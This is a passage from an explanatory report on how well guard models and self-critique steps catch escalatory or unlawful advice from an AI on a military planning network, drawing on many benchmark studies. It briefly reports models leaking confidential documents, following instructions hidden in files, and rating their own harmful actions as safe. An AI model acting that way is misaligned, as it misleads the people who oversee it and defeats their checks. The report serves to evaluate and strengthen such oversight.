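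An auditor could run a simple version of this test on the officer's network. She would have the guard model check an answer that recommends moving 600 soldiers toward the border, first under a rule that allows moves of up to 1,000 soldiers and then under one that allows up to 300. If the guard model gives the same verdict both times, it isn't applying the rule.

Real policies also contain exceptions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote 3,000 policies for 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule that each conversation broke. The easiest policies had independent rules. Harder ones added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest also used invented concepts that a model had to learn from the policy itself. The table gives the share of conversations for which the model's list was exactly right:

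| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, asked about one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

This scoring is harsh, because the conversations broke about six rules each on average, and a guard that identified five of the six would get no credit even though it would have flagged the conversation. The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a concern for military use, because rules on force often include exceptions such as self-defense. Asking the guard about one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but a policy with exceptions had about 29 rules on average, so the guard would have to run about 29 times per answer.

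### Long texts, other languages and agents' actions

Chen and colleagues also tested what happens when a bad passage makes up only a small part of a long text. They took short passages from 17 existing tests and surrounded them with harmless text from Wikipedia, making 30,400 samples. They tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose settings. The share of bad samples that four of the guards caught changed as follows:

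| Guard | 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% |

Across all settings, the detection rate fell by about 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while the false-alarm rate barely changed. To test whether length alone caused the drop, the researchers filled other long texts with copies of the bad passage. Detection fell by only about 18 points in those texts, so the harmless text around the passage caused most of the original drop.

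Splitting the text into shorter pieces and checking each one helped considerably. On the officer's network, this could catch a reckless sentence in a ten-page plan. But if an option and its warning ended up in different pieces, the guard could flag an answer that was acceptable as a whole.

A long conversation differs from text padded with Wikipedia filler. Kang and colleagues found that guard models were more reliable on conversations than on single requests, so an operator should test both conversations and long documents.

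A guard can also fail to give a usable verdict. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's replies didn't follow the required format. *UDHRBench* (2026), which compares models' judgments about human rights violations with people's, found that the safety filter built into the model Fanar often refused to judge, especially when the response was bad. If the wrapper treats a missing verdict as a pass, the worst answers could be the most likely to get through.

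Most guard models learn mainly from English. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), which tests guards in English and several African languages, every family of models did best in English. gpt-oss-safeguard-20B reached an F1 of 97.3 out of 100 in English, but the researchers warn that such scores are a "deceptive ceiling" that doesn't carry over to less widely used languages. Analysts who work in one of those languages need a guard tested in that language.

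Off-the-shelf guards do especially badly with agents, where the danger may lie in an action rather than the wording. In *ASEval* (2026), Qwen3Guard caught 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful agent runs and wrongly flagged 2.7% to 5.2% of harmless conversations. Llama Guard 3 caught at most 5.6% of harmful runs.

*ToolSafe* (2026) tested guard models on agents' individual actions, such as running a program or sending a message. Qwen3Guard caught 85% of unsafe actions on one dataset, but only 7.6% and 1.7% on the other two. An operator who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the guard.

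Training a guard model on the kind of material it will check can greatly improve detection. *BraveGuard* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard, after retraining on records of agents at work, caught 95.2% of unsafe runs in a separate test, ATBench. The paper's accuracy figures imply that the retrained model also wrongly flagged about one in five safe runs. The developers measured this themselves, but the result suggests that the low detection rates in the other tests come largely from a mismatch between training and use.

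*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) points out that guard models mostly look for forbidden actions and not for required steps that an agent has skipped. The same problem applies to text on the officer's network, where an answer fails the agreed test if it includes a risky option without a warning. A guard trained to spot dangerous sentences could easily overlook a missing warning.

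These rates are also lower when determined users try to get bad outputs past the guard.

### Anthropic's figures from real traffic

Most published rates come from test sets, but Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic measured their classifiers on real traffic. From December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, they ran the newest version on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a "shadow deployment", where it scored the traffic without blocking anything.

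The system has two stages. First, a detector that needs very little computing power reads the internal activity of the model writing the answer. It sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier that needs more computing power, and the system combined the two scores to decide whether to flag the exchange. The two-stage system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the original system, and used about one-fortieth of the computing power needed to check everything with a single large classifier.

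Even if every flag had been wrong, the false-alarm rate would have been about 0.05%, far lower than in the public tests. However, Anthropic doesn't report what share of the bad exchanges in this traffic the system caught. Finding out would be hard, because someone would have to search an enormous number of unflagged conversations for a few bad ones.

The rate is also low because the classifier covers a narrow subject. Few ordinary users discuss anything that resembles making a nerve agent, so the classifier can ignore most conversations. On a war-planning network, nearly every conversation is about the use of force.

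Anthropic set the thresholds for several versions so that each would flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. An operator could use the same method to produce only as many flags as its reviewers can handle, but it would have to set the threshold using its own traffic, because one that flags 0.1% of WildChat might flag a large share of the officer's requests.

An integrator might not be able to copy the low-compute first stage, because that stage needs access to the model's internal activity. An integrator that can only send requests and receive answers would need a separate guard model to screen everything.

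### Why most alarms can be false

Llama Guard 3, a 2024 model, caught 54% of the unsafe chats and wrongly flagged 11% of the safe ones in ToxicChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In that test, 59% of its alarms were correct. Jin and colleagues, who built the system for proving that a guard had run, conducted the test.

But the figures imply that about 23% of the chats in the test were unsafe. Bad outputs should be much rarer in a working system, and the share of alarms that are correct depends on how rare they are:

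share of alarms that are correct = (share bad × detection rate) ÷ (share bad × detection rate + share good × false-alarm rate)

If one output in 1,000 is bad, this gives

(0.001 × 0.54) ÷ (0.001 × 0.54 + 0.999 × 0.11) ≈ 0.005

Only about 0.5% of the alarms are correct, although the guard is exactly as accurate as before. For 100,000 outputs, the numbers would be:

| Share of outputs that are bad | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
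|---|---|---|---|
| 23%, as in the test | 12,420 | 8,470 | 59% |
| 1% | 540 | 10,890 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 54 | 10,989 | 0.5% |

A reviewer who spent one minute on each alarm in the last row would need 184 hours, or 23 eight-hour days. She would read 480 flagged answers a day and typically find two or three bad ones. She would not see another 46 bad answers, because the guard had missed them.

Reviewers in this position may learn to dismiss alarms almost automatically, as doctors sometimes do with drug warnings. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.5% of the time, so a supervisor who checked only accuracy wouldn't notice. A better check is to add some known bad answers to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches.

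Improving the guard's detection rate does little to help reviewers. If the guard caught every bad output but still flagged 11% of good ones, only 0.9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught only 54% of bad outputs but flagged just 0.1% of good ones, about 35% of its flags would be correct. A guard for rare events therefore needs an extremely low false-alarm rate if people are going to review its flags.

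A second check, like Anthropic's, can lower that rate. Suppose a slower model re-examined the 11,043 flagged outputs and kept 90% of the correct alarms but only 1% of the false ones. Reviewers would then receive about 159 alarms, 49 of them correct. They could read them all in an afternoon, but the second check would miss five more bad answers.

Secrecy makes reviewing even harder because fewer people may read the flagged answers. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests, on three open guard models, whether software can estimate if a guard's verdict is right without a person reading the text. Some versions use only a numerical fingerprint of the text. Such estimates could help decide which flagged answers a cleared reviewer should read first, but someone would still have to check some of the answers to know whether the estimates were accurate.

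### Escalation and unlawful targeting

No public test appears to measure how well a guard model detects escalatory advice or unlawful targeting. Neither Kang and colleagues' test nor Zhang and colleagues' test covers military operations. The results for toxic chats and weapons questions are therefore the best available evidence, but there are good reasons to doubt that they apply to military operations.

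Guard models could wrongly flag harmless military text because ordinary military language often looks harmful. Sadhu and colleagues report that WildGuard flagged 75% of a set of harmless prompts written to look harmful. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 general-purpose models on 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The models rarely refused, but terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger some of the refusals. The study did not test guard models, but a guard trained on civilian conversations could react to the same words.

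A bad answer, such as an order to move a battalion forward, may also contain no alarming words. To judge such an order, the guard has to compare the rules with the situation, which most guards failed to do in Sadhu and colleagues' test.

*WARBENCH* (2026), a study of military decisions, could help someone write a proper test of guard models. It gave general-purpose models 136 scenarios and sorted the violations of the law of war in their answers. Disproportionate force made up 38% of the violations, attacks on protected sites 27% and indiscriminate attacks on civilians 19%. A guard that recognized only indiscriminate attacks on civilians would miss most of the violations.

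*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) separately counts how often models choose purely civilian targets and dual-use targets, such as a bridge or power station that serves both civilians and the military. Attacking a purely civilian target is clearly unlawful, but attacking a dual-use target may be lawful if the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. A guard could reasonably block a recommendation to attack a purely civilian target, but it should probably send a recommendation to attack a dual-use target to a lawyer.

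*Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing a military guard. It simulated a military checkpoint with drones and robots. A language model planned how to carry out each command, and a judge step compared the plan with rules such as verifying people's identity before escalating. One command, to send everything to the east gate, was designed to conflict with a rule that every gate must stay covered.

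Gemma-2B, the best of four small models, succeeded on all ten commands. This is encouraging, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. The judge was the same model as the planner with different instructions, so this was closer to a model reviewing itself than to an independent guard. The judge's own verdict was also one of the two measures of success, though Gemma-2B passed the stricter, purely rule-based measure too.

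An operator that claims its guard detects escalation therefore needs its own test results, not just published ones. To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, the operator would have to run the guard on about 3,000 acceptable military answers without a single flag. Most of those answers should discuss the use of force, because the guard will screen such answers every day.

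## How well models correct their own answers

An operator with no such test results for its guard model may point to another check, the self-critique step that reviews a draft before the guard model sees it. In the border-crisis example, this step added a warning to the missile strike. Operators use the term "self-critique" for at least four procedures:

| Procedure | On the officer's network | What it adds |
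|---|---|---|
| Reflection before answering | The model writes private notes about the risks, then drafts its answer | More thinking |
| Review of a finished answer | The model rereads its draft in the same conversation and revises it | A second look |
| Review by a second copy | A new session of the same model receives the request and the draft | A second look by a copy that didn't write the draft |
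| Review with outside evidence | The model compares the draft with a source document, a tool's result or a list of rules | Information that didn't come from the model |

The de-escalation prompt in Elbaum and Panter's wargame was reflection before answering, so its success says little about reviewing finished drafts.

A guard model is a separate model that only returns a verdict, so it doesn't reflect before answering or revise its own draft. It is a second copy of the officer's model only if the operator has given that model new instructions and called the result a guard. When a guard receives a written policy, its check resembles a review with outside evidence, although many guards apply such policies poorly.

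### Early experiments

Researchers call it "intrinsic self-correction" when a model revises its answer without outside evidence. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer questions, criticize their answers and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on school math problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often looked relevant, so asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it to switch to one of them.

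Earlier studies had reported large gains, which Huang and colleagues traced to how those experiments were designed. In some, the researchers used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never had a chance to change a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-3.5's score on the math problems rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with that help but fell to 75.1% without it.

Another study had put useful instructions only in the review prompt. When Huang and colleagues moved them to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and reviewing them lowered the score to 75.1%. An operator could make the same mistake by putting its escalation rules only in the review prompt. Moving them to the system prompt might work better and would cost less.

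### What newer models do

Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer and often check it along the way. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of these models and found that over 90% of their reflections confirmed the answer the model had already reached. Many of those answers were correct, so a high rate of confirmation isn't necessarily a fault.

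Asking a model to review its answer in a separate step can help a lot on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with and without this review. On logic puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, the review removed about 66% of errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%.

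On a set of multiple-choice reasoning questions, the same model's review changed 12.75% of its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. These changes nearly cancelled out, so accuracy fell only from 35.0% to 34.5%. The accuracy figures alone therefore don't show that the review changed whether about a quarter of the answers were correct.

Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIS*, tested 13 more recent models on a task that depends on judgment. Each model had to choose the best of four designs for a computer system, using a simulator with a deliberate flaw. In half of the problems the flaw made the simulator recommend the wrong design, and in the other half the recommendation was still right. After choosing, the model had to review its choice and name any limitation of the simulator that mattered. Each model made 174 choices:

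| Model | Right at first | Corrected | Spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 153 | 14 | 1 | 166 |
| Grok 4.7 | 102 | 23 | 9 | 116 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89 | 31 | 10 | 110 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89 | 17 | 15 | 91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 87 | 0 | 1 | 86 |

GPT-6 Astra's result is much better than anything in the 2023 experiments. GPT-5.6 Terra's review rejected 17 bad recommendations but also 15 good ones, so it seems to have become more likely to reject recommendations without getting better at telling good from bad. A review prompt that tells the officer's model to look for escalation could have a similar effect, and if every option carried a warning, she would soon ignore them.

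Some of the gains may not come from self-correction. The review prompt drew attention to the simulator's limitations, and the models could open files they had skipped the first time. GPT-5.6 Sol read the flawed code in 4% of its first attempts but in 80% of conversations overall. Hwang and colleagues didn't test whether the extra time and reading would have helped as much without a review.

### Blind spots for a model's own errors

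A model might fail to correct an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it doesn't apply that knowledge to its own text. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the user's message contained a mistake such as "1 + 1 = 3". In the other, the mistake appeared in the model's own answer, and the model could continue from there. Tsui then calculated

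blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own text ÷ share corrected in the user's text)

For example, a model that corrects 80% of errors in the user's text but only 28% of the same errors in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot for 14 models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so these models evidently could correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

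The blind spot was small or negative in reasoning models. Tsui attributes the difference to training data, because ordinary training examples rarely show anyone making a mistake and then fixing it. Fine-tuning one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%.

The 64.5% figure applies to errors that Tsui planted. When models saw their own natural errors presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. These rates are minimums for what the models could have caught, but they suggest that models can't catch many of their natural errors, whoever the errors are attributed to. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) had more favorable results with planted errors in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They found that a range of open models, including some without training in long reasoning,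 often corrected mistakes inserted into their own working.

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same action both in a new conversation and right after producing it. The models tended to rate the action as safer or more correct when it was part of their own earlier output. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve computer code that followed a malicious instruction hidden in the files when the code was their own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, and 0 when it had just leaked them itself.

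The bias depended mainly on whether the code appeared in the model's own part of the conversation. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and neither did more reasoning. An operator can therefore avoid much of this bias by sending the draft to a new session.

The bias also makes a common test misleading, in which an auditor gives the model prepared bad answers to critique. In the code test, Khullar and colleagues measured how often a model rated working code above faulty code. It did so 99% of the time in a new conversation but 89% of the time when it rated its own code in the same response. When another model had written the code, the same-response format still scored 99%. An auditor who uses prepared answers could therefore miss the bias entirely, so she has to let the model write the answers it reviews.

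### Why a fresh copy may repeat the mistake

A new session removes the conversation but not the training that led to the error. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged its own answers in a new session and accepted 71% of the wrong ones. All six were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models', even when they couldn't see which model had written them. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high for their own. A model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

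Hiding the first answer didn't solve the problem. When a model answered the question again from scratch, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. Repeating the review also helped little. After five rounds, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and approved by the model.

The researchers got better results when they replaced the general question "is this answer correct?" with a narrow one about a visible detail that would show whether it was. On the officer's network, asking "does every option that uses force include a warning?" would probably work better than asking "is this answer safe?" The models tested were small and worked with images, so the rates may not apply to the latest language models.

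Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found a similar pattern in text. They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems and measured the benefit of a checker as

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

If 70% of a model's answers are correct, and 80% of those the checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 10 percentage points. Models gained most when a model from another family checked their answers and least when they checked their own. For strong reasoning models, the gain from self-checking was close to zero. One fairly harmless reason is that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already checked their work unprompted in 96% and 73% of their answers, respectively, so another check had less to find.

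Stronger models may also make errors that are harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation mistakes, compared with 22% of DeepSeek's. DeepSeek more often set up the problem wrongly or made a logical mistake, and rereading the solution rarely reveals those errors.

### Do models favor their own work?

Researchers also use models as judges to grade or compare answers, and some judges prefer their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this preference persisted even when judges had to apply a list of specific criteria. It was stronger when a judge recognized its own output.

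Researchers disagree about how strongly models favor their own answers. A judge that wrongly chooses its own answer may just be bad at judging hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compared judges with a control group on 37,448 pairs of answers, and only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control level. Some judges underrate their own answers. In one test reported in *UDA* (2025), models' ratings of their own answers ranged from 38% below to 90% above those of other judges.

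*Hard2Verify* (2025), which tested models on advanced mathematics, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at finding errors in its own answers than in other models' answers. This could be favoritism, or Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 was also worst at finding them. An operator can't know whether a model favors its own answers without testing that model.

### When two checks make the same mistake

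A second check is less likely to catch errors the first one missed if the same model does both. The usual argument for self-critique, that two checks are better than one, depends on the second check catching those errors.

Suppose 10% of the draft answers on the officer's network are wrong. If a critic catches 70% of the errors and the model fixes all of those, 3% of answers are still wrong. But the operator may have measured the 70% on other models' errors. If the critic catches only 30% of its own kind of error, 7% of answers stay wrong. The review may also spoil some good answers:

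| Errors caught | Good answers spoiled | Answers wrong after review |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 3% |
| 30% | None | 7% |
| 70% | 5% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 5% | 11.5% |

In the last row, the network would do better without self-critique. A critic that catches 30% of errors helps only if it spoils fewer than about 3.3% of the correct answers.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they separately accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then

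share both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If one checker accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept 0.5% if their errors are independent. In the worst case, the weaker checker accepts every false claim that the better one does, and both accept the same 5%. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 between models of the same family, using one method of reading the models' internal activity. If the two checkers' errors had that correlation, both would accept about 2.9% of false claims, nearly six times the figure for independent checkers.

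Using a model from another family lowered the average correlation to 0.26, which would give about 2.2% here. But in the actual tests, on 15 open models, the share of false claims that both models accepted changed little, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. Lu and colleagues found a clearer benefit from mixing families, perhaps because their checkers read whole solutions instead of single claims. An operator choosing a second model should probably consider its accuracy first and then who made it.

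Adding more checkers doesn't remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models together provided about as much information as two independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

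This problem may get worse as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

### The case for self-critique

Self-critique is easy to add because the operator needs only another prompt, whereas a guard model for escalation needs training data, testing and server capacity. Reviewing a draft in the same conversation also saves computation because the system can reuse work from the first answer, but that is where Khullar and colleagues found the bias.

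The model can also check its draft against the officer's request and the intelligence reports that the wrapper retrieved, while a guard model may receive only the answer. If a report lists two days of fuel for the brigade and the draft lists ten, the model could detect the discrepancy, but a guard without the report could not.

Self-critique can work well when there is something definite to check. In *LUCID* (2026), GPT-5-mini judged whether individual reasoning steps were sound. One round of review raised its accuracy from 79.0% to 85.7% and cut false alarms from 144 to 76 in 1,000 steps, and the model still caught about as many unsound steps as before.

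The model can check the definite points in the officer's answer, such as whether there are four options, whether each fits within 48 hours, and whether the strike has a warning. It would find it much harder to check whether moving an allied battalion would deter the hostile brigade or provoke it, because it would have to rely on the same judgment that produced the draft. An operator could reasonably use self-critique for the definite points and a separate reviewer, preferably a person, for the rest.

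### Evidence an operator should supply

In the invented harness test of the officer's wrapper, self-critique alone reduced the failure rate from 20% to 15%, which sounds like a modest but safe improvement. From the saved drafts and revisions, the tester could also count what happened to each of the 900 answers:

| | Acceptable after review | Failed after review |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable draft (720) | 684 | 36 |
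| Failed draft (180) | 81 | 99 |

The review fixed 45% of the bad drafts and spoiled 5% of the good ones. The 36 spoiled answers are worth examining. If the model dropped warnings while shortening the text, for instance, a better review prompt might prevent most of the damage. The operator should publish all four numbers, because the two failure rates alone would not show how many good answers the review spoiled.

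The drafts must come from the deployed model, with its own system prompt and documents. The operator should also report how often the review changes an answer, because a review that changes almost every answer may be replacing good drafts for no reason, and one that changes almost none may only add delay. Stav and colleagues tested a word game in which Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result.

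Automatic scoring can make self-critique look better than it is. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that apparent gains in models with up to 12 billion parameters came mostly from format changes that made the revised answers easier for the scoring program to parse. Experts who read the answers themselves are less likely to mistake a change in format for a better answer.

The version without self-critique should also get the same amount of computation, since a review takes at least one extra call to the model. Huang and colleagues compared a debate among copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote, using nine responses for each. The debate got 83.0% of the math problems right, and the vote got 88.2%. Officers can't take a majority vote on free-text advice, but the operator could use the extra computation for longer reasoning before the first draft.

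The operator has to repeat the comparison whenever the model changes. In Hwang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, which come from the same company, started with the same score, but with the same review prompt Sol gained 21 right answers and Terra gained only two.
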